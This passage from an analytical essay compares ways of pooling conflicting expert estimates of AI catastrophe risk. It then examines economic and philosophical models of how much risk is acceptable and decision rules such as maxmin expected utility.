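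Dietrich and List choose between the geometric and multiplicative formulas by asking whether the experts have the same information. If they share all of it and only interpret it differently, their agreement is not extra evidence, and a group whose members all say 90% should report 90%. But if each reached 90% from a much lower starting point because of private evidence, the combined evidence supports a figure above 90%. The forecasters in the worked example had shared their reading and arguments, so by this test the geometric mean is the right way to combine their estimates. The case for it is far from proven, since Dietrich and List concede that nobody has yet derived geometric pooling from fully compelling principles. They think linear pooling can be justified as a fair way to represent everyone's opinion, but not as a way to reach the truth.

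With the geometric mean, the pooled probability of a catastrophe can also depend on whether the ways it could happen are counted separately or together. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. Geometric pooling produces 75%, 15% and 10%, so the last two outcomes total 25%. If the analysts merge those two outcomes before pooling, they get 32%. An agency could therefore change its estimate of AI risk just by asking about misuse and loss of control separately. The arithmetic mean gives the same answer either way. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can have both this consistency and external Bayesianity, although Dietrich and List note the trivial exception of adopting one expert's opinion and ignoring everyone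 else's.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that, on questions with known answers, logarithmic pooling (taking a geometric mean) typically does better than linear pooling, and linear pooling often beats more elaborate methods, which tend to overfit past data. These results favor the geometric mean for ordinary forecasts, but they are weaker evidence when the estimates differ by a factor of 250 and nobody can check the answer.

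### Whose estimate deserves more weight

The choice to weight experts equally can also change the decision. In the worked example, raising the concerned experts' weight from 50% to 52% under the geometric mean changes the advice from proceeding to delaying. Under the arithmetic mean, the government should proceed only if the sceptics get more than 92% of the weight.

The obvious reason to weight forecasters unequally is past accuracy, and AI forecasters have a short-range record. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI compared forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores with the results. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. The forecasters did worse on Cybench, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

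Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to predicting catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-range accuracy in its 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so these results give an analyst no reason to raise or lower the pooled estimate.

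Even the accuracy scores are hard to interpret. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasters can score well on such questions by expecting continuity, but the two camps disagree about whether to expect continuity. AI did reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

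*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the subject, relative to superforecasters, who are skilled at prediction. It also cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failed forecasts.

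The tournament supported pooling in general, as the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Extreme answers also have little effect on a median, but when opinion splits into two equal camps with a gap between them, one more person on either side can move the median across much of the gap.

Analysts can sometimes judge an expert's reliability from the expert's other answers. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of Mr X, who asks two professors he has never met whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He also asks each of them how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor thinks this quite likely, Mr X should also ignore that professor's answer about where Nixon lives. A government that asks experts only for their probability of catastrophe would miss this kind of warning.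 To check their reliability, it could also ask for the probability of each step in the argument and for forecasts about next year.

### Splitting the difference or holding firm

When track records don't show which experts are more reliable, the question remains how far anyone should defer to an equally competent person who disagrees. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, discuss a case from David Christensen. Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly. One works out in her head that each share is $43, and another, just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen argues that both should think the two answers equally likely. Neither can dismiss the other by pointing to her own calculation, because that calculation is what they disagree about, so any reason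 to distrust the other person has to be independent of the dispute.

The philosopher Adam Elga also defends the "equal weight" view. Suppose two equally good judges watch a long series of horse races, and whenever they disagree about who won, one of them stays 70% confident that she is right. She would gradually become convinced that she was the better judge merely because they kept disagreeing, without ever learning who won. Elga thinks this is absurd.

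Kelly (2011) objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that equal weight makes the original evidence irrelevant. In his example, two peers study the same evidence, which supports 20% confidence in a hypothesis. One becomes 80% confident and the other 20%. Under equal weight both move to 50%, so the person who read the evidence correctly has to change her mind as much as the person who misread it. Worse, if the evidence supports 30% but two peers misread it as 70% and 90%, they will settle on 80%, and this is reasonable on the equal weight view. Kelly once held that a person who had read the evidence correctly could simply keep her opinion. He later argued that she should consider everything she knows, including the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees, which may change her mind a lot or hardly at all depending on the case.

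*A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* replies that making no change at all in response to disagreement is extremely implausible if belief comes in degrees. This counts against Kelly's earlier view more than his later one. Weatherson (2013) objects in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who accepts the equal weight view should become less confident in it, because many competent philosophers reject it.

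The two sides disagree less about what an adviser should do than they seem to. Kelly accepts that someone who knows nothing except what a group of peers think should give their opinions equal weight. A minister with two numbers and an hour to decide is roughly in that position. On Kelly's view, an adviser with time to study the arguments should also use what she learns from them. Christensen's condition still usefully limits her reasons for discounting an estimate. She may discount the concerned experts because of how the study's organisers recruited them, or the superforecasters because they underestimated AI progress, but she may not discount either group because its number strikes her as ridiculous.

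The experts may not regard one another as peers, because each side can see the other as mistaken about many related questions, such as the pace of AI progress. An adviser with no settled view on these questions has less justification for favouring one side.

Giving each estimate equal weight still requires a formula for combining them. Kelly illustrates the equal-weight view by averaging credences of 50% and 10% to get 30%, the arithmetic mean. Taking the geometric mean of the odds would instead give 25%. In the worked example, two advisers who both split the difference could recommend opposite decisions because they used different formulas.

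### Keeping the range

Some philosophers doubt that a body of evidence always supports exactly one credence. If they are right, two camps could disagree without either being unreasonable, and combining their estimates into one number would hide that. Analysts can instead report a set of probabilities, like the set for drawing a black ball from Ellsberg's urn. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, one person thinks a claim is 20% likely and another thinks it is 40% likely, and their collective opinion might be the interval from 20% to 40%.

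In the worked example, the interval runs from 0.1% to 25%. New information changes each probability in the set separately, so after the alarming safety test the range would be 1% to 77%. The range widens even though everyone has become more worried. Nobody needs to choose a starting point or decide whom to trust, and a reader can see how far apart the experts are.

A set of probabilities may not settle the decision, because proceeding has the lower expected loss at the low end of the interval and delay does at the high end. The government then needs a further rule for choosing between them. It also has to decide whose estimates can extend the range, since a single eccentric expert could stretch it from almost zero to almost one. An interval also includes values, such as 10%, that neither camp accepts. A set containing only 0.1% and 25% would describe the disagreement more accurately.

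### Belief and plausibility

A wide probability range can reflect conflicting evidence or a lack of evidence, and the range alone does not show which. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes distinguishing the two with Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in 1976.

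Lohn asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides have one, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance. Someone who is asked for a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three known sides has a star.

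An expert's opinion can take the same form, as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. For the star, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn calculates probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance and gives the star a probability of 1/3. That is a substantial assumption, because someone who thought each hidden side equally likely to be starred or blank would put the chance of a star at 5/12.

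Lohn's formula gives a probability of 25% for both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. An expert with the first triplet knows a great deal and thinks the evidence mostly points away from catastrophe, while an expert with the second knows almost nothing. A government might respond to the first by weighing costs and to the second by funding research, but a survey that asked only for a probability would record the same answer from both experts.

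Combining triplets takes more work. Lohn's example has two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are certain that there will be no catastrophe in the remaining cases, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the calculation goes as follows:

- The experts agree on catastrophe to the degree 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- They agree on no catastrophe to the degree 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
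- They conflict to the degree (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29.

Yager's rule treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance, which gives 0.03 to catastrophe, 0.68 to no catastrophe and 0.29 to ignorance. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29, which gives 0.042 to catastrophe and 0.958 to no catastrophe. Multiplicative pooling from even odds gives the same result. The 0.042 is lower than either expert's estimate because each expert counts as independent evidence that no catastrophe will happen.

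The result depends even more on what the analyst assumes about the 85% and 80% that the experts did not assign to catastrophe:

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, with each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
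| Certainty of no catastrophe, with each expert only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both assume that the experts have independent evidence, so neither seems appropriate for the forecasters in the worked example, who shared so much information. When experts have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a version of logarithmic pooling.

Lohn also shows that the sceptical and concerned groups could have the same belief in catastrophe. A triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics would give a probability of 0.1%, while [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group would give 25%. Both groups would see equally little evidence for catastrophe, but they would disagree about how much evidence there is against it and how much is unknown. Studies of whether safeguards work might then do more to reconcile them than more studies of dangerous behaviour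 in AI systems.

This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the two groups for triplets. Lohn thinks their beliefs probably do differ, because the concerned group relied on a precedent that is evidence for catastrophe, while the sceptics relied on one that is evidence against it.

Lohn acknowledges that the method's rules for combining evidence can give very different answers, that no rule is always best, and that some cases lead to paradoxes. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that AI will do no serious harm and 1% certain that it will kill a tenth of humanity, while another is 99% certain of extinction and 1% certain of the death of a tenth. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree about, so it gives 100% certainty that a tenth of humanity will die, an outcome both experts thought very unlikely.

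Experts would have to guess at belief and plausibility, just as they guess at probability, and with less practice. Lohn accepts that the new numbers might be less accurate, but values them mainly for communicating uncertainty.

Lohn warns against treating belief and plausibility as the lower and upper limits of a probability, citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory. This interpretation can fail when experts conflict. In the example above, Dempster's rule puts both limits at 4.2%, although the experts had said 15% and 20%. Pearl nevertheless agrees that the theory offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". A government can use some of that language without adopting either rule. Lohn advises continuing to ask experts for a probability, and also asking them how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

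### When not to pool

When the options are fixed and their costs are agreed, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is enough to calculate each option's average expected cost. The two groups' expected costs of proceeding are 1 and 250 units. Their average is 125.5 units, which is also the expected cost at the pooled probability of 12.55%.

This stops being true when the camps disagree about more than one thing. Suppose the sceptics thought that delay would not reduce the danger, while the concerned experts still thought it would halve it. Delay would then prevent no expected loss on the sceptics' view and 125 units on the concerned experts' view, for an average of 62.5. But if an analyst averaged each quantity separately, the chance of catastrophe would be 12.55% and delay would remove a quarter of the danger, a combination of beliefs that no expert holds. Delay would then prevent only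 about 31 units of expected loss. If delay cost 40 units instead of 10, the first calculation would favour delay and the second would not.

Some statisticians have argued that a pooled opinion need not behave like a person's, because nobody holds it. Dietrich and List similarly distinguish a consensus, which everyone comes to believe, from a compromise, which the members of a group use only when they act together. A pooled probability of AI catastrophe is at best a compromise, and it can be a poor basis for planning. For example, the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future is 2045, the sceptics' is 2450, and the average is about 2247. A government that prepared for that date would be two centuries late if the concerned group is right and two centuries early if the sceptics are. It would do better to ask how each policy would perform under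 both forecasts.

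## Counting the cost of a missed danger and of a false alarm

The two pooled estimates in the worked example, 12.6% and 1.8%, led to opposite advice because the government's action threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which delay is worthwhile, lies between them. The threshold depends on how much would be lost by missing a real danger and by delaying for a false alarm, and people who agree about AI can still disagree about those losses. Published calculations of how much risk is worth accepting range from about 0.001% to 97%.

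### The action threshold

Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if the government proceeds and *L* the loss if it happens. Protection costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the danger. Proceeding has an expected cost of *pL*. Protection costs *C* for certain and leaves an expected loss of (1 − *r*)*pL*, so it is the cheaper option when

C + (1 − r)pL < pL, or p > C/(rL)

In the worked example, delay loses 10 units but halves the chance of losing 1,000, so it is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 10/(0.5 × 1,000), or 2%. The arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates, 12.6%, is far above this threshold, and the geometric mean, 1.8%, is just below it. If 1.8% is right, delaying is a mistake, but it adds only about 1 unit to the expected loss, compared with about 53 units for proceeding if 12.6% is right.

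The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Threshold | Advice at 1.8% | Advice at 12.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | Proceed | Delay |
| Delay costs 100 units, not 10 | 20% | Proceed | Proceed |
| Delay removes 5% of the danger, not half | 20% | Proceed | Proceed |
| Catastrophe costs 10,000 units, not 1,000 | 0.2% | Delay | Delay |

The dispute between the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned experts' 25% affects the decision only if the threshold lies between those figures. Even the sceptics would advise delay if a catastrophe cost more than 20,000 units, and even the concerned experts would advise the government to proceed if delay cost more than 125. A government may therefore benefit more from studying the costs than from asking for another round of forecasts. This approach runs into problems if the loss is treated as unlimited, because any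 probability above zero would then justify protection.

### What safety is worth in money

To use the formula, we have to measure lost lives and lost income in the same unit. When US agencies write safety rules, they value an average American life at about $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies that figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year (about $85,000). If the danger will arrive once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5% to 10% of income every year to remove it could be reasonable.

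Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP, the country's annual output) in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. It was also clear that the virus was killing people, so we can learn little from the comparison about what people will pay to avoid a danger that half the experts dismiss.

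The amount people would pay for safety also differs from the amount they should spend, because spending may not reduce the risk much. Jones's baseline case has a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would lower it only to 0.75%. Even so, the best policy in his model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

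Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates the condition as

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, and *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives. WTP, the willingness to pay, is the value of eliminating all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. In ten years, the remaining life of an average American will be worth about 120 years of consumption at today's level, so removing half of a 1% risk to that life is worth 0.6 years. The product ξ × *T* × WTP is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the money were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and it would be best to spend nothing.

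The product is proportional to the risk, so with Jones's other assumptions it reaches 1 when the risk is about 0.33%. This risk level is an action threshold for safety spending, and the two groups of experts' estimates are also on opposite sides of it.

Since the right values are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk varied between 0% and 2%, the share of it that could be removed between none and all, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13%. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose. Someone sure the risk was 0.1% would choose a much narrower range and usually find that the best level was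 zero.

None of these results includes future generations. Including one more generation, as large as the present population, raises the baseline from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. In slides from August 2025, Jones makes the more modest claim that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, is easy to justify.

The simple multiplication works only for small risks. At the concerned experts' estimate of 25%, it would put the value of safety at $2.5 million per person, or 29 years of output, which people could not pay. Jones's full model avoids this problem because each extra dollar becomes harder to give up as spending rises. But it assumes that AI will arrive on schedule however much society spends, so it can't be used to estimate the losses from a delay.

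### Trading extinction risk for growth

Delay postpones the benefits of AI as well as the danger. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk those benefits could justify. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that society uses it, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should keep using AI. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

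How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. In that case, society should stop only once consumption has risen 55-fold. This takes 40 years, and the accumulated chance of extinction by then is 33%.

The coefficient of relative risk aversion is higher when extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer, and it is 1 for logarithmic utility. At a coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when the accumulated risk reaches 4%. At 3, it should accept a risk of only 2%. Above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume, so those who already live comfortably have little to gain from a gamble.

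Even under logarithmic utility, the 33% figure depends heavily on the assumed annual risk. If each year of use carried a 2% chance of extinction instead of 1%, the loss would be equivalent to 12% of consumption and the gain only 10%, so society should never start and the acceptable total risk would be zero. It is misleading to cite Jones for the view that a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable without mentioning this.

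The results are less cautious if AI also lengthens lives, for example by curing diseases, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumer goods do. According to Jones's slides, someone with a coefficient of 3 would accept a risk of 2% or less for faster growth alone, but about 25% if AI also halved death rates. The calculation treats a death from cancer and a death from AI as equally bad, so only the total risk to each person matters. That is a reasonable way to think about one's own survival, but it leaves out the difference between some people dying while others live on and everyone dying.

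*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, contains a similar calculation with more extreme results. A benevolent planner chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and an AI-controlled economy that grows 30% a year but carries a one-off risk of immediate extinction. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year. With a coefficient of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner would accept a risk of up to 0.28%. The limit is about 45% under logarithmic utility and about 0.001% with a coefficient of 2.

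The planner with a coefficient of 1.5 would therefore go ahead at the sceptics' 0.1% but not at either pooled estimate. The logarithmic planner would go ahead even at the concerned experts' 25%. Two governments with the same estimate of the danger could still make opposite decisions if they disagreed about how much extra wealth benefits people.

The lowest figures also depend on how far above subsistence people are assumed to live. The planner measures well-being from a subsistence minimum, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This puts their well-being so close to its ceiling that growth can add almost nothing. If people consumed 50 times the minimum, the same equations with a coefficient of 1.5 would give a tolerable risk of about 9% instead of 0.28%. Jones sets his scale by the value people place on a year of life, which helps explain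 why his figures are so much higher at the same coefficient.

Discounting also has strange effects. At a discount rate of 3% a year, well-being 196 years from now counts for about 0.3% of its value today. The planner who refuses a 0.3% chance of immediate extinction would therefore accept certain extinction 196 years after AI takes control.

If nobody can prevent the arrival of such AI, the logarithmic planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The economy in this scenario grows at 30% a year, so even after that cut, people would be back to their original standard of living in about seven years. The figure reflects how rich the planner expects everyone to become, so it is not a suitable budget for safety research today. Growiec and Prettner's broader conclusion, that the world spends too little on safety, would hold even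 if the figure were much lower.

### When delay costs lives

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) measures the harm of delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by the number of people who die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom, a philosopher known for his early warnings about AI, thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

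Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

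The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait until the technology is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the danger by a fixed percentage each year, while ordinary causes kill people at a rate of 2.5% a year. The best waiting time is

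t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where *p₀* is the danger today and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls. The death rates before and after a successful launch, *m₀* and *m₁*, are 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the danger | Launch when the danger reaches | Wait if it starts at 25% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
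|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 20% | 10% | 4.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |

If the danger starts at the sceptics' 0.1%, waiting would not be worthwhile at any of these rates. Most of the delays are short because the danger falls either so quickly that a long wait is unnecessary or so slowly that too many people die in the meantime. Bostrom also considers the possibility that researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In that case, he favours moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

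The most obvious omission is people not yet born. Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many philosophers that future generations matter enormously, and Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises him for leaving them to a later paper. In an online discussion, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complex view, worth studying separately, and thinks it describes governments' behaviour better than a view that gives every possible future person equal weight.

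That may be true of governments, but even a little concern for the future changes the answer. One reader of the paper proposed a test in which people give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, this sacrifice lengthens the wait from about 9 years to 22 and cuts the danger at launch from 32% to 16%.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Surgeons ask their patients before operating, and here the patient is all of humanity. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström suggests requiring a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that a majority would agree, because he thinks most people would be appalled if someone asked what chance of death in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. They might change their minds after thinking about it, but a planner who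 assumes they would is making the decision for them.

Another reader pointed out that Bostrom's formula gives the same answer if *x* is the share of humanity that dies. By this arithmetic, killing 97% of people to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years is as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the first option monstrous, but for anyone who cares about the future the second is worse, because the first leaves survivors who could have descendants.

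Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. He also sees a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing a technology to go ahead, and notes that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons not to treat the two cases alike, but they are also reasons not to choose a launch date by life expectancy. The reader answered that the more elaborate models have the same problem, with lower percentages.

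The comparison with surgery also assumes that no other treatment is available. Bostrom accepts that a much longer wait would be justified if ageing could be treated effectively without superintelligence. Jones raises the possibility of concentrating on narrow AI, for example in medical research. If narrower tools could produce most of the cures, delaying the most capable systems would cause far fewer deaths than the daily death toll suggests.

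### What else a false alarm costs

Besides postponing medicine and growth, restrictions can have other effects, and some of these change how much danger a delay removes.

The response of rivals may matter most. Suppose that in the worked example delay still makes the developer's own system safer, but a less careful competitor uses the time to catch up, so the total danger falls by 10% instead of half. The threshold rises from 2% to 10%. If the competitor's progress increases the total danger, that delay isn't justified at any probability of catastrophe. Bostrom describes several ways delay could increase the danger. Development might move to secret projects or less cooperative countries, or into the military if the rules exempt national security. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended.

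Restrictions can also concentrate power. Large companies can afford the lawyers and safety tests that a licence requires more easily than small ones, so licensing may protect the companies that are already ahead. To enforce a ban, governments would have to monitor who uses large amounts of computing power, and Bostrom fears that a strong system of control could push society towards totalitarianism. A government that counts the collapse of democracy as a catastrophe, as the Delphi study did, would have to consider that danger both when it restricts AI and when it doesn't.

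False alarms also reduce public trust. If a government stops AI development too early and nothing seems to have been wrong, the public may refuse to support a later pause that is needed. The same can happen after a justified delay, because it looks the same to the public as a false alarm.

Nobody has measured these effects for AI, and their size depends heavily on the policy. A company ahead of its competitors can use part of its lead for extra testing without new enforcement, and its pause ends when the others catch up. An indefinite international ban carries far more of the risks on Bostrom's list, though it would leave fewer places for careless rivals to work.

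### How often past alarms were false

Critics of precaution often warn that it will lead governments to regulate many risks that are trivial or do not exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner looked for real examples in *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (2007). By searching the literature and interviewing specialists, they collected 88 cases that somebody had described as false positives. Hansen and Tickner returned to the results in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), written for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

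Hansen and Tickner accepted only four of the 88 cases as genuine false positives. One was the US government's 1976 vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The other three were the regulation of saccharin, the regulation of food irradiation, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In most of the remaining cases, the risk turned out to be real, the science was still unsettled, or no government had regulated the supposed risk. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is a poor reason to avoid precaution.

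The review shows that critics of regulation have used many bad examples. It does not show that only 4 in 88 precautionary measures are mistakes, because the 88 cases are alleged false alarms, not a sample of all measures. The list leaves out needless rules that nobody wrote about and harmless products that companies abandoned because they expected a ban. Also, once a government bans a substance, researchers have less reason to study it. The science may then stay unsettled even if the substance is harmless, and the review did not count unsettled cases as false alarms.

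A list of missed dangers has a similar bias. Most of the case studies in the European Environment Agency's reports are false negatives, in which someone gave an early warning and nobody acted. People remember those warnings because they came true. A fair comparison would start with all the warnings scientists gave at a particular time, including the forgotten ones, and follow what happened to each.

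Even an unbiased record of this kind would be an uncertain guide to AI. The four false alarms cost money, and the swine flu campaign also led to some deaths, but none of the four held back a technology with uses in almost every industry. If Bostrom is even partly right about the medical benefits, one false alarm about AI could do more harm than all four together.

### Who bears each error

Totals for society don't show who gains and who loses. A missed danger would harm everyone, including people in countries with no AI industry and no influence over the launch. A false alarm does most harm to people who cannot wait. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and many will die before a safer system arrives. Jones similarly finds that people with little to spend would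 accept more risk for higher consumption. Both arguments depend on the benefits reaching these people, which would not happen if, for example, they could not afford a new drug.

The company that builds the system faces different costs. Suppose it is worth 20 units and would bear 5 of the 10 units that delay costs. Its shareholders would lose at most 20 units in a catastrophe, not 1,000, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. The company's threshold is then 5/(0.5 × 20), or 50%, while society's is 2%. Its directors could agree with the concerned experts that the chance of catastrophe is 25% and still find it profitable to proceed. They would presumably also care about their own lives and families, which would lower the threshold, but these are a tiny part of the total loss.

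Competition makes the difference larger. If other companies will build a similar system anyway, one company's delay might remove only 5% of the danger. Its threshold becomes 5/(0.05 × 20), or 500%, so delay would be unprofitable at any probability of catastrophe. A national government that considers only its own citizens faces a milder version of this problem, because much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on foreigners and a rival country might not wait.

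*The Economics of p(doom)* raises the concern that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an exceptional tolerance for existential risk, will make the decision. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are closer to the logarithmic case, in which a 33% risk can be acceptable. Regulators may instead be too cautious, because the public will blame them for approving a system that causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will blame them for blocking one that would have led to a cure.

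Jones suggests governments might tax the specialised chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. The tax would also make large systems more expensive, but it would not make a company pay for a catastrophe it caused. Legal liability would, but only until the company went bankrupt. A company worth 20 units cannot pay for a loss of 1,000, so a government that wants it to respect the 2% threshold has to act before the launch.

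## Choosing a decision rule without an agreed probability

Suppose the government does not pool the two estimates. It accepts the costs in the worked example but cannot say whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 25%. Each option then has two expected losses, one under each expert group's estimate, as well as a worst possible outcome.

| Option | Expected loss if the sceptical experts are right | Expected loss if the concerned experts are right | Worst outcome |
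|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Delay | 10.5 | 135 | 1,010 |

The choice would be easy if one option had the lower expected loss in both columns. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that nobody should choose an option if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. That principle does not help here, because delay is better only if the concerned experts are right. Manski thinks that a further rule can make the choice among the remaining options reasonable, but cannot prove one of them best.

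### A single probability

The oldest rule, which dates from the eighteenth century, is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. If option *f* has utility *u(f(s))* in each possible state of the world *s*, and that state has probability *p(s)*, then

EU(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s))

The losses in the example already measure how bad each outcome is, so the government looks for the option with the lowest expected loss. Which option that is depends, as before, on how the government pools the experts' estimates.

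The main argument for the rule comes from Savage's postulates of rational choice. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, object that the postulates don't determine which probabilities to adopt. Even in medicine, the many past cases often don't settle the probabilities. In May 2010, five online calculators' estimates of the same 70-year-old smoker's chance of developing heart disease within ten years ranged from 25% to 53%. Gilboa and Marinacci doubt that it is rational to base important decisions on an arbitrarily chosen probability rather than admit to not knowing it.

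A defender of expected utility can answer that the rules which do without a single probability have faults of their own.

### The worst expected result

The best-known alternative comes from the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. The decision-maker starts with a set of probabilities, *C*, works out each option's expected utility under every member *P* of the set, and keeps the lowest figure:

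V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

The best option is the one with the highest *V*. For losses, this is the option whose highest expected loss is smallest. The highest expected loss is 250 for proceeding and 135 for delay, so the government delays.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from conditions on a person's choices, two of which are especially important. Under "certainty-independence", someone who prefers one option to another still does so after mixing both, in the same proportion, with the same sure result. Under "uncertainty aversion", if two bets seem equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either. Suppose an urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. A player who tosses a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on has an even chance of winning whatever the mix, and someone who dislikes unknown chances may well prefer this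 to choosing a colour without the coin.

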